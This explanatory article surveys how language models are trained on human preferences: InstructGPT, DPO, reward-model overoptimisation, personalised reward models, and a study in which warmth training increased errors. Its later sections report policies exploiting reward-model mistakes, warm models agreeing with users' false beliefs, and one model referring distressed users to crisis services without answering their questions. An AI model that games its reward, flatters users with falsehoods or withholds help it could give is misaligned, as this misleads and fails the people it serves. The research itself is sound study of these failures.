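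In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to improve the quality of the labels. They sent comparisons to annotators in large batches, which left time to check quality. They also trained the annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because annotators now chose between two summaries, where picking at random would give 50% agreement.

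Simple copying did poorly with these annotators on Reddit posts. For news, they still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed with them after checking. So the 2019 annotators were probably taking a shortcut when they favoured copied text for Reddit posts, but for news their preference may have been partly a fair judgement of weak human summaries.

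Better labelling also produced better models. After training on a dataset that grew to 64,832 comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) wrote summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. People preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter version even more often, and the rate was still about 65% after a correction for their greater length. However, the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

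### From summaries to a general assistant

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, extended the method from one task to almost anything a user might ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which has up to 175 billion parameters, and used prompts that customers had typed into an OpenAI web page, along with some that annotators wrote. The training had three steps:

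1. Annotators demonstrated good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine answers from the models, and a reward model learned from the rankings. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one reading of a prompt yielded many comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning raised the predicted reward on about 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model produced by the first step.

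Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the given text, InstructGPT added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3, and its training made it worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training largely reversed these losses on the tests.

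About 40 contractors passed a screening test and supplied the demonstrations and rankings. They agreed with each other 73% of the time. To see whether the reward model had merely learned these people's quirks, the researchers trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the unfamiliar contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the familiar ones. The learned preferences therefore carried over to other contractors, but the contractors had to guess what customers wanted. A single reward also cannot satisfy two users who want different answers to the same prompt.

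The annotators' instructions also changed between training and evaluation. When producing training data, annotators put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really care about.

### Training without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning on a reward model is expensive and often unstable, because the policy must keep writing new text while other large models score it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip this step by reading the formula for the best policy backwards. Rearranged, it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

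r(y) = β ln[π(y) / ρ(y)] + c

The constant c depends on the prompt, and calculating it would require a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so for two replies to the same prompt, c cancels out. The probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−g)]

where g = β ln[π(A) / ρ(A)] − β ln[π(B) / ρ(B)]

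The gap g replaces the difference between the two rewards. In the earlier example with β = 1, the probability of the cheerful reply rose from 10% to 23% and that of the flat one fell from 90% to 77%. The gap is then ln(2.32) − ln(0.853) = 1, which equals the difference in reward that produced the change.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy to reduce the loss −ln P for the reply the person chose. This makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger when the policy's implied reward is higher for the rejected reply. The policy acts as its own reward model, and training needs only a fixed set of comparisons.

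Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for ordinary reinforcement learning from the same comparisons. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

The derivation shows that both methods have the same optimum, but with limited data one may get closer to it than the other. In its basic form, DPO doesn't collect people's judgements of the new behaviour that training produces. This matters little for a simple style, where Ziegler and colleagues found that early comparisons were enough, but fresh comparisons made a clear difference in their summarisation experiments. Developers can collect more comparisons from the improved policy and repeat the training, though this makes DPO less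 simple.

### When the learned reward rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when a policy is optimised too strongly against its reward model. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked annotators to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, but with further training they got worse while the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

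Mapping this effect in detail would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the results. They then trained policies on the smaller models' rewards and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the policies' answers.

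The learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL between the policy and its starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. According to the formula, the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b). A policy that drifts 2.7 times as far as the peak has therefore lost everything it gained.

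Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner.

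Random errors alone would not normally make quality fall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus noise, choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing answers whose scores were raised by noise. True quality still rises, but more slowly than the learned reward. Gao and colleagues prove this for well-behaved kinds of noise and conclude that something else must have contributed to the fall. One likely cause is that the reward model makes systematic mistakes on text unlike its training data.

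The KL penalty did not solve the problem in these experiments. For any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only stopped the policy from drifting further, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It uses GPT-4 as the judge and finds that Gao's formula fits the results well.

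These curves show only part of the risk, because the gold model had learned from annotators and probably reproduced their shortcuts. If it had learned from the 2019 Reddit annotators, it would probably have given steadily higher scores to a policy that copied more and more sentences.

### The part human comparisons play now

By 2026, many developers were using automatic checks instead of learned reward models wherever they could. A program can check the answer to a maths problem or run a piece of code, and such a check is harder to exploit than a prediction of what people like. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without any human comparisons, because a program could check every task and a learned reward model would only have added noise. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes preferring automatic checks and using a learned reward model for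 prompts without a clear right answer.

When training uses both checkable rewards and human preferences, the human preferences often come last. The language model in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) went through three stages of reinforcement learning, almost entirely on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and then a short RLHF stage for chat. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar order at Amazon. They put RLHF last of eight training stages because its reward is the easiest to exploit, and a late stage gives the policy less time to exploit it. They relied on public data and commissioned no new human judgements for any stage, including RLHF.

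*JudgmentBench* (2026) names pairwise preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria for a good answer) as the two dominant sources of training signal for tasks that a program cannot check. A language model can both apply rubrics and make the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model generates preference data from a list of principles written by people, as summarised in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026). *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a model the full text of Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and several answers to a prompt, and has it pick the answer that fits the constitution best. People's judgement then enters mainly through the written principles, and a mistake in how the model interprets them can affect every comparison.

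Developers still use human comparisons to train the largest systems. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes both training aimed at the values in that constitution and crowd workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF to align their models with people's preferences but disclose little about the process. The detailed recipes come mostly from developers who publish their models, so these recipes may not be typical of the leading companies.

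Comparisons still work best for tasks close to what they did for GPT-2 in 2019. According to *What Broke & Why*, training on preferences shapes a model's taste well but its correctness poorly. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the official assistant built from the same starting model.

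## Reward models fitted to one user

A single reward model for everyone, like InstructGPT's, can serve many users badly when their tastes differ. Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's users want short answers, 40% want long ones, and everyone always picks the length they like. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the short answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

Training amplifies that small difference. Under the formula for the best possible policy, it multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(ln(1.5) / β). With β = 0.1, this is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. A model that began by writing short and long answers equally often will write short ones 98% of the time after training, whoever is asking. All users got the length they wanted half the time before training, but now the majority gets it 98% of the time and the minority 2%. The overall share of answers with the right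 length has risen from 50% to 60%, so a developer who checks only the average will see an improvement.

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed this problem as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who they are or what they want the answer for. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes one consequence. If most people slightly prefer an outcome that badly harms a minority, the reward model ignores the minority. Because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel, 60 users who find a safety warning slightly tedious can outvote 40 who need it.

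Siththaranjan and colleagues addressed this with a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer. A wide range is a sign that people disagree about the answer, but it does not show which answer a particular user would prefer.

### Inferring a hidden description of the user

Poddar and colleagues' own method, variational preference learning (VPL), infers the missing context from a few of the user's earlier choices. It needs no age, nationality or other personal details, only several comparisons that the developer knows came from the same person. For a language model, it works as follows:

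1. A language model converts each reply in the user's comparisons, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers.
2. A second network, the encoder, takes in these lists and the user's choices, and outputs a description of the user, z, which is also a list of numbers. A few choices leave room for doubt, so the encoder gives a range for each number, and the software draws z from these ranges.
3. The reward model takes in a new reply y together with z and outputs a reward r(y, z). The same reply can therefore score highly for one user and poorly for another.

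The Bradley–Terry formula applies as before, with r(A, z) and r(B, z) as the two rewards. The encoder and the reward model train together to reduce

loss = −ln P(the user's choice, given z) + w × KL

where KL measures how far the encoder's ranges for this user are from a fixed bell curve that is the same for everyone, and w is a small weight. Without the KL term, the encoder could give every user in the training data an arbitrary code, which would be no help with a newcomer. Nobody tells the encoder what the numbers in z should mean. They only have to help predict choices.

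The policy can also take z as an input. During training, the software draws many values of z from the bell curve, and the policy learns to earn a high reward for each. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder infers z and the same policy adapts without further training. Comparisons don't determine the scale of a reward, so the learned rewards were far larger for some values of z than for others, which made the policy harder to train. Poddar and colleagues solved this by replacing the reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the behaviour to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

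VPL's policies were trained on simulated robot tasks, such as moving a bowl to whichever of five places the user preferred. In a maze where users wanted the agent to go to different places, training on a single shared reward led it to a place none of them wanted. With VPL, it reached the right place about as reliably as an agent given each user's reward. Choosing the questions that would reveal the most about z, the variable representing a user's preferences, halved the number that users had to answer.

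For language, Poddar and colleagues tested only the reward model. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored replies for several qualities. From it they created two simulated users, one who always picked the more helpful reply and one who always picked the more honest one. After seeing two to eight of a user's choices, a version of VPL based on GPT-2 predicted 74.75% of further choices correctly, compared with 49.84% for a reward model shared across users. With four simulated users, the figures were 61.49% and 53.48%.

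Part of the gap comes from the design of the test. The researchers removed the pairs on which users agreed, so in the two-user version, the users prefer opposite replies in every remaining pair. A shared reward model can hardly do better than chance on such pairs. People often agree on ordinary questions, so the gain from fitting a model to each user would be smaller there.

### Adding up shared rewards

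Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe users in a simpler way. Their method, PReF, assumes that people care about the same few qualities but weigh them differently. A user's reward for a reply y is

r(y) = λ₁ φ₁(y) + λ₂ φ₂(y) + …

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are base rewards, which are the same for everyone, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are this user's weights, which can be negative.

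Suppose there are two base rewards, brevity and warmth, and a user's weights are 1.5 and −0.5, so she likes short replies and finds warm ones slightly off-putting. One reply scores 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. Her rewards are

- 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 for the short, cool reply
- 1.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0 for the longer, warmer one

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap of 1.1 into a 75% chance that she prefers the short reply. For a user with the opposite weights, −0.5 and 1.5, the rewards are −0.1 for the short reply and 1.2 for the other, so the chance falls to 21%.

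Shenfeld and colleagues learn the base rewards from data. They arrange people's choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. If a few qualities explain most of the choices, singular value decomposition can split the table into rough estimates of the users' weights and the base rewards, which training then refines. The split is not unique, because the base rewards can be mixed or rescaled and the weights adjusted to give the same predictions. A learned base reward therefore need not match a quality that people have a name for. However, when GPT-4 labelled the main differences the model had learned, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

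For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and the software estimates only six or eight weights. It shows the user pairs of replies to compare, each time choosing the pair for which its prediction is most uncertain. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

The finding that five comparisons are enough to beat a shared reward comes from simulated users. GPT-4o simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise and formal replies. After five comparisons from a user who was not in the training data, replies chosen with PReF beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time, as judged by a language model. This rose to 83% after ten comparisons and 85% after 20. VPL reached 78% after five comparisons but stopped improving at 80%. A separate reward model for each user needed more than 500 of that user's comparisons to reach its full accuracy.

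Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of replies. The software used the first 15 comparisons to estimate the person's weights and the other 15 to test the result, and the volunteers were not told about the change. In each test pair, one reply was GPT-4o's usual reply and the other was a revision of it that the software had picked from a large pool as the best fit for the volunteer's weights. The volunteers preferred the personalised replies 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

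This is better evidence than the simulations, particularly as the base rewards came entirely from GPT-4o's role-play. But some volunteers chose the personalised reply almost every time, while others had little preference. The study also doesn't show how much of the advantage came from personalisation, because a revised answer may simply be better than a first draft. A comparison with revisions picked for a different volunteer would have separated the two effects.

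A weighted sum is of little use if all its parts measure the same thing. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that combine several scoring components, with weights that depend on the prompt. Ordinary training produced components that behaved almost identically. The researchers then added terms to the loss that encouraged the model to rely on few components for each prompt, use all of them across prompts, and make their scores less alike. When they adjusted the weights to new preferences using 50 examples, the model's score rose by 25.81 points, compared with 9.57 without the extra terms. In a separate test, the extra terms lowered overall accuracy by two to three points.

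### Putting a personal reward to use

The simplest way to use a personal reward is to have the chatbot write several drafts and show the user the one with the highest score. This was the only option in the volunteer study, since the researchers could not retrain GPT-4o. It works with any chatbot, but every extra draft takes computing time, and the result can be no better than the best draft.

Steering influences the text while the model is writing it. A second model estimates the reward each possible next token is likely to lead to, and the software raises the probability of tokens with higher estimates. This does not change the first model's parameters, so it can serve many users with different reward weights, but the software needs access to its token probabilities.

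Training a policy on the reward can change its behaviour the most. Training a separate policy for every user would be too expensive, so VPL trains a single policy that takes z as an input. Other researchers train one model per base reward and blend the models' parameters to suit the user.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that training is also riskier than choosing among drafts. The researchers used six general reward models, which had no information about the individual user, to improve a small language model's answers to people's questions. A larger model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met the asker's criteria. The untrained model averaged about 0.14. Picking the best of 16 drafts raised this to between 0.18 and 0.23, depending on the reward model. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.33 with two of the reward models but lowered it to 0.09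 and 0.08 with two others. The training used no KL penalty, which left the policy free to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

A developer can also put the user's wishes or history in the prompt instead of using a personal reward. Shenfeld and colleagues compared this with PReF using PRISM, a dataset for which about 1,500 people from many countries judged chatbot replies and wrote instructions for their ideal chatbot. Replies that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF, which steered the model's writing, reached 76.7% with five answers per user and 80.2% with ten. Language models stood in for the participants, so the result does not show which replies the participants would have preferred.

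Written instructions can also express a wish that a person's choices contradict. One PRISM participant asked for a loyal friend who gives honest feedback and doesn't make something negative sound very positive. If this person tends to pick flattering replies, a chatbot trained on a reward fitted to those picks will flatter them more. In the café example, where 69 of 100 users chose praise over a warning, personal rewards would give the other 31 the warning they wanted, but the 69 would still get praise, including those whose plans did not deserve it.

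### When the user's history makes no difference

A hidden description helps only if it differs between users in a way that predicts their choices. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL's descriptions often don't differ in this way. They tested this by inventing an opposite for each user, who made the reverse choice in every comparison. In a simple task about favourite pets, a working encoder gave the user and the invented opposite opposing descriptions, but in the runs that failed, it gave both the same one.

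On the four-user version of UltraFeedback, VPL failed in all six settings that Kim and Kim tried, which combined two sizes of language model with three weights for the KL term. None of the numbers in z varied noticeably between users. With the smaller model, VPL's accuracy was 57.03%, compared with 57.07% for a shared reward. The loss is partly the cause. The reward model receives the full text of each reply and can predict many choices from that alone, so z adds little at first. Meanwhile, the KL term penalises any z that depends on the user, and the encoder can reduce this penalty to zero by giving every user the same bell curve.

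Kim and Kim's fix adds a loss term that pushes the encoder to give opposite users opposite descriptions. It also lets the description take more complex forms and lets its influence on the reward vary. The fix prevented the failure in every setting and raised accuracy on the four-user data to 61.56% with the smaller model and 62.21% with the larger one. On the two-user data, the gain over a shared reward was only about one point.

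Putting earlier comparisons directly into the reward model's input avoids compressing them into z, but it has a similar weakness. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that received a user's past comparisons as text, with the chosen and rejected replies labelled. They then reversed all the labels, which should describe a person with the opposite tastes. The models' predictions stayed the same in 85.95% of the cases they had originally predicted correctly.

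The models did use the history. On the two-user data, supplying it raised one model's accuracy on its training examples from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new examples was only 53%. The model had apparently learned to use clues such as which questions a user had asked before, which helped it with familiar users but revealed little about their taste.

Wang and colleagues propose changing a small part of the reward model for each user instead. For each past comparison, their method updates a table of parameters W by

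W_new = W_old + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where k⁺ and k⁻ are lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected replies inside the model, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the size of the step. (The ᵀ means that the product of v and the difference is a table rather than a single number.) New replies that resemble the chosen ones then score higher, and those that resemble the rejected ones score lower. If someone swaps the labels, k⁺ and k⁻ change places and the update reverses exactly. In the label-reversal test, 77.81% of predictions now changed, and accuracy on new examples from the two-user data rose to about 75%.

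In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues reran VPL on the two-user data. It got about 50% right, far below the 74.75% that Poddar and colleagues had reported, and Kim and Kim's repaired version got between 51% and 53%. The three teams used different language models, and Kim and Kim's test pairs must also have differed, since even a shared reward got 62% of them right. VPL's success therefore seems to depend heavily on the setup. Weighted sums did better in Wang and colleagues' tests, where Cai and colleagues' method, which fits each user's weights on shared reward functions, got about 70% right.

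### What other users' choices can teach

VPL and PReF learn a new user's taste quickly because they have already learned from other people how tastes vary. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) works out how varied those people must be. Kang assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of base rewards, as in PReF, and that each user's favourite reply has a reward higher than the next best by at least a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, the earlier users' weights must cover every direction of variation in the base rewards that could change which reply is best for someone.

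Suppose everyone in the data has weights of 1.5 for brevity and −0.5 for warmth, or some multiple of these. Their choices then depend on one fixed mixture of the two qualities, so a model could not learn from them how replies score on each quality separately. It therefore could not learn to serve someone who likes replies that are both short and warm. Adding thousands more users with the same tastes would not help, so the data would need a few users with different weights.

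Kang proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for fast learning, measured by the total reward users lose when the system recommends something other than their favourite reply. If the condition holds, this total stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even with a simple algorithm that always relies on its current best estimate. Otherwise, the loss keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, for any algorithm in a broad class. In Kang's simulation with ten varied users, almost all the loss came early.

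The theorem may help explain why experiments disagree. Kang cites 2025 work by Rezk and colleagues in which methods without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones, both at predicting choices and at producing good replies. If the users in a dataset are too alike, a personalised method has little to learn from them. But real preferences may not be weighted sums of a few qualities, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

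### Testing rewards on real people's questions

Ma and colleagues' benchmark is closer to real use than the two- and four-user tests. It has 2,830 questions people had asked about arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of criteria for what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one reply that met the criteria and one that avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the reply that meets the criteria higher.

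The highest accuracy in any subject area was 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions. A personal reward model could score higher, because Gemini-3-Flash saw neither the criteria nor the person's earlier posts. Even without them, it could do better than chance because personal criteria overlap with what most people want and the replies differed somewhat in general quality. On society questions, for example, human raters gave the replies that met the criteria an average of 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others 4.30.

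When Gemini-3-Flash received the true criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.78% and 99.09%. This shows that the task is solvable when the person's preferences are known, although the accuracy is probably inflated because the same model had written the replies to fit those criteria. The difficult part is inferring the criteria from a person's history. Adding earlier posts directly to the input of general reward models made them less accurate. When Ma and colleagues trained another model to turn the posts into a list of likely criteria, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it.

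A version of VPL that received a summary of these posts got between 62.70% and 70.52% right, depending on the subject. The benchmark has only one question per person, so VPL had no earlier comparisons to learn from, and the result is weak evidence of how well the original method works.

A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark is also only a rough guide to how good the resulting answers will be. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to improve a chatbot, and compared their ranking by accuracy with their ranking by answer quality. The correlation was 0.26 for choosing among drafts and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These figures are higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but the least accurate reward model led to the second-best answers with both methods.

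### Simulated users, stereotypes and privacy

Most of the evidence for personal rewards comes from simulated users because suitable data from people is scarce. PReF needs many people to judge the same pairs of replies, but PRISM's participants mostly judged different ones, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to fill in the missing judgements. Simulated users are easier to learn from than people. When GPT-4o plays a user with two fixed traits, that user's preferences are the same on every topic, and a weighted sum describes them almost perfectly. Poddar and colleagues made their simulated users less reliable by reversing some of their answers, and VPL still beat a shared reward when a quarter of the answers were wrong. But random errors don't reproduce the way a person's preferences can change with the topic, such as wanting a short answer about a recipe and a long one about a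 diagnosis.

With only five answers from a user, the system's predictions about her are based mostly on data from other people. If users who like short replies usually also dislike warmth, someone who picks a few short replies may get cold ones too. PReF limits this by keeping the weights close to zero until there is enough evidence for larger ones, and both methods can select further questions where their estimates are most uncertain.

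Stereotypes can also enter through the simulated users. For PRISM, the language model used each participant's profile, which could include age, gender, religion, ethnicity and country of birth, to predict which reply that person would prefer. An earlier project found that such predictions correlate well with people's real preferences. But the predictions may be wrong about people who are unusual for their group, and a reward model trained on them could pass these errors on to real users who never disclosed their religion or ethnicity.

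Leaving out such details does not fully protect privacy either. In Poddar and colleagues' experiments, the hidden descriptions of different kinds of user formed separate clusters, so anyone with access to the descriptions could sort users in the same way. Weights for brevity and formality reveal little, but weights fitted to choices on controversial prompts, such as those Shenfeld and colleagues selected from PRISM, may amount to a summary of someone's opinions. If the base rewards have readable labels, a provider can at least show users their weights and let them correct mistakes, which is much harder when nobody can interpret the numbers.

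## Training language models to sound warmer

Training a language model to sound warmer can also change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether tone can change on its own. They trained five language models to sound warmer, and the models then made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. A user who likes warm replies may only want the same information in a kinder voice, and tailoring a chatbot to that taste does no harm as long as the information stays the same. According to *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page about tone settings, users can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe".

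### Learning from rewritten replies

The researchers started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They filtered out unsuitable content, sorted the rest by type of request (factual, creative, advice and so on) and sampled equally from each type. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies, and they had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to sound warmer. According to a preprint of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to preserve all factual details while adding empathy, reassurance and informal language, as if "speaking directly to a trusted friend". They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

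Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o then learned to imitate the warm replies. This is supervised training, like the first step of InstructGPT, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the warm reply. Because nobody compared replies and there was no reward model, the experiment cannot show that learning from people's choices makes a chatbot less accurate. It can still show whether changing a model's tone also changes other behaviour, which matters for every method of tailoring. If warmth and agreement tend to come together, a chatbot trained with a reward for warmth may start agreeing with users who never wanted it to.

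### More errors, especially with sad users

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

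Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The researchers estimated this with a logistic regression, which allows for differences between tasks and models and assumes that the training multiplies the odds of an error by a fixed factor, here exp(0.4266), or 1.53. A model that was wrong 5% of the time would become wrong 7.5% of the time, and one that was wrong 25% of the time would become wrong 34%. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, which does not match this average.

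Some versions of the questions included a remark about the user's feelings, their relationship with the chatbot or the stakes. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but it narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) gives an example in which the user thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model called the subject an intriguing piece of history and claimed that declassified documents supported the idea that he had escaped.

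When users stated false beliefs, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. It was also about 7 points higher when users stated no belief, so only the remaining 4 points or so reflect greater sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user.

### Was warmth the cause?

Further training can damage a model whatever style it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the three largest models on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

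Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the experiment also needed models trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. They made this comparison with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. Training on the original replies often harmed performance as much as training on warm ones, or more. Llama's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either set of replies. DeepSeek's accuracy on trivia fell from 49% to 35% with the original replies, but only to 44% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between ShareGPT's long conversations and the short questions in the tests.

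Both results can be right. Shi and colleagues used small models and almost ten times as much training data, which could cause more damage unrelated to tone. They also tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, which give a warm model less opportunity to soften its answer than free text does. In the Oxford experiment, the cold models trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and kept their accuracy, so a mismatch in the data cannot explain the warm models' errors. The cause is less certain for Llama-8b and Mistral-Small, which had no cold versions.

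The two teams also disagree about emotion. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to their test questions and found that honesty under pressure rose in all six models they tested this way. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six, partly because one model sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services without answering their questions.

Another difficulty is that the Oxford team's idea of warmth goes beyond tone. The team instructed GPT-4o to validate users' feelings, and a model that learns to do this may also validate their beliefs. A chatbot that only used contractions and friendlier words might not lose any accuracy.

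### When training rewards warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and errors might go together. People who want to be kind often soften the truth, so a model trained on human writing may learn to associate warmth with softening the truth. Alternatively, annotators may reward warmth over correctness.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weak bias towards agreeable replies in three public collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, but there were exceptions. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots'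 replies, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points when users made false moral or interpersonal claims.

The same Meta researchers then trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring its replies. They chose 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude write a rubric for each value and another for its opposite. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training, models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for models rewarded for the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to encourage agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed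 results.

Shi and colleagues rewarded empathy directly in one run with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model became more empathetic, but its honesty and factual recall declined and it became slightly more sycophantic. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests the trade-off is not limited to supervised training.

### Chosen settings and inferred traits

By the end of 2026, users of the leading chatbots could adjust the tone themselves. ChatGPT has presets under the heading "Base style and tone", which in December 2025 were Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*. That month, OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that each can be set to more, less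 or default.

Users can also write their own instructions, and ChatGPT can remember preferences from earlier chats. OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, may override a preset. The presets do not affect everything the chatbot writes, so a user who selects Friendly and asks for code should still get ordinary code.

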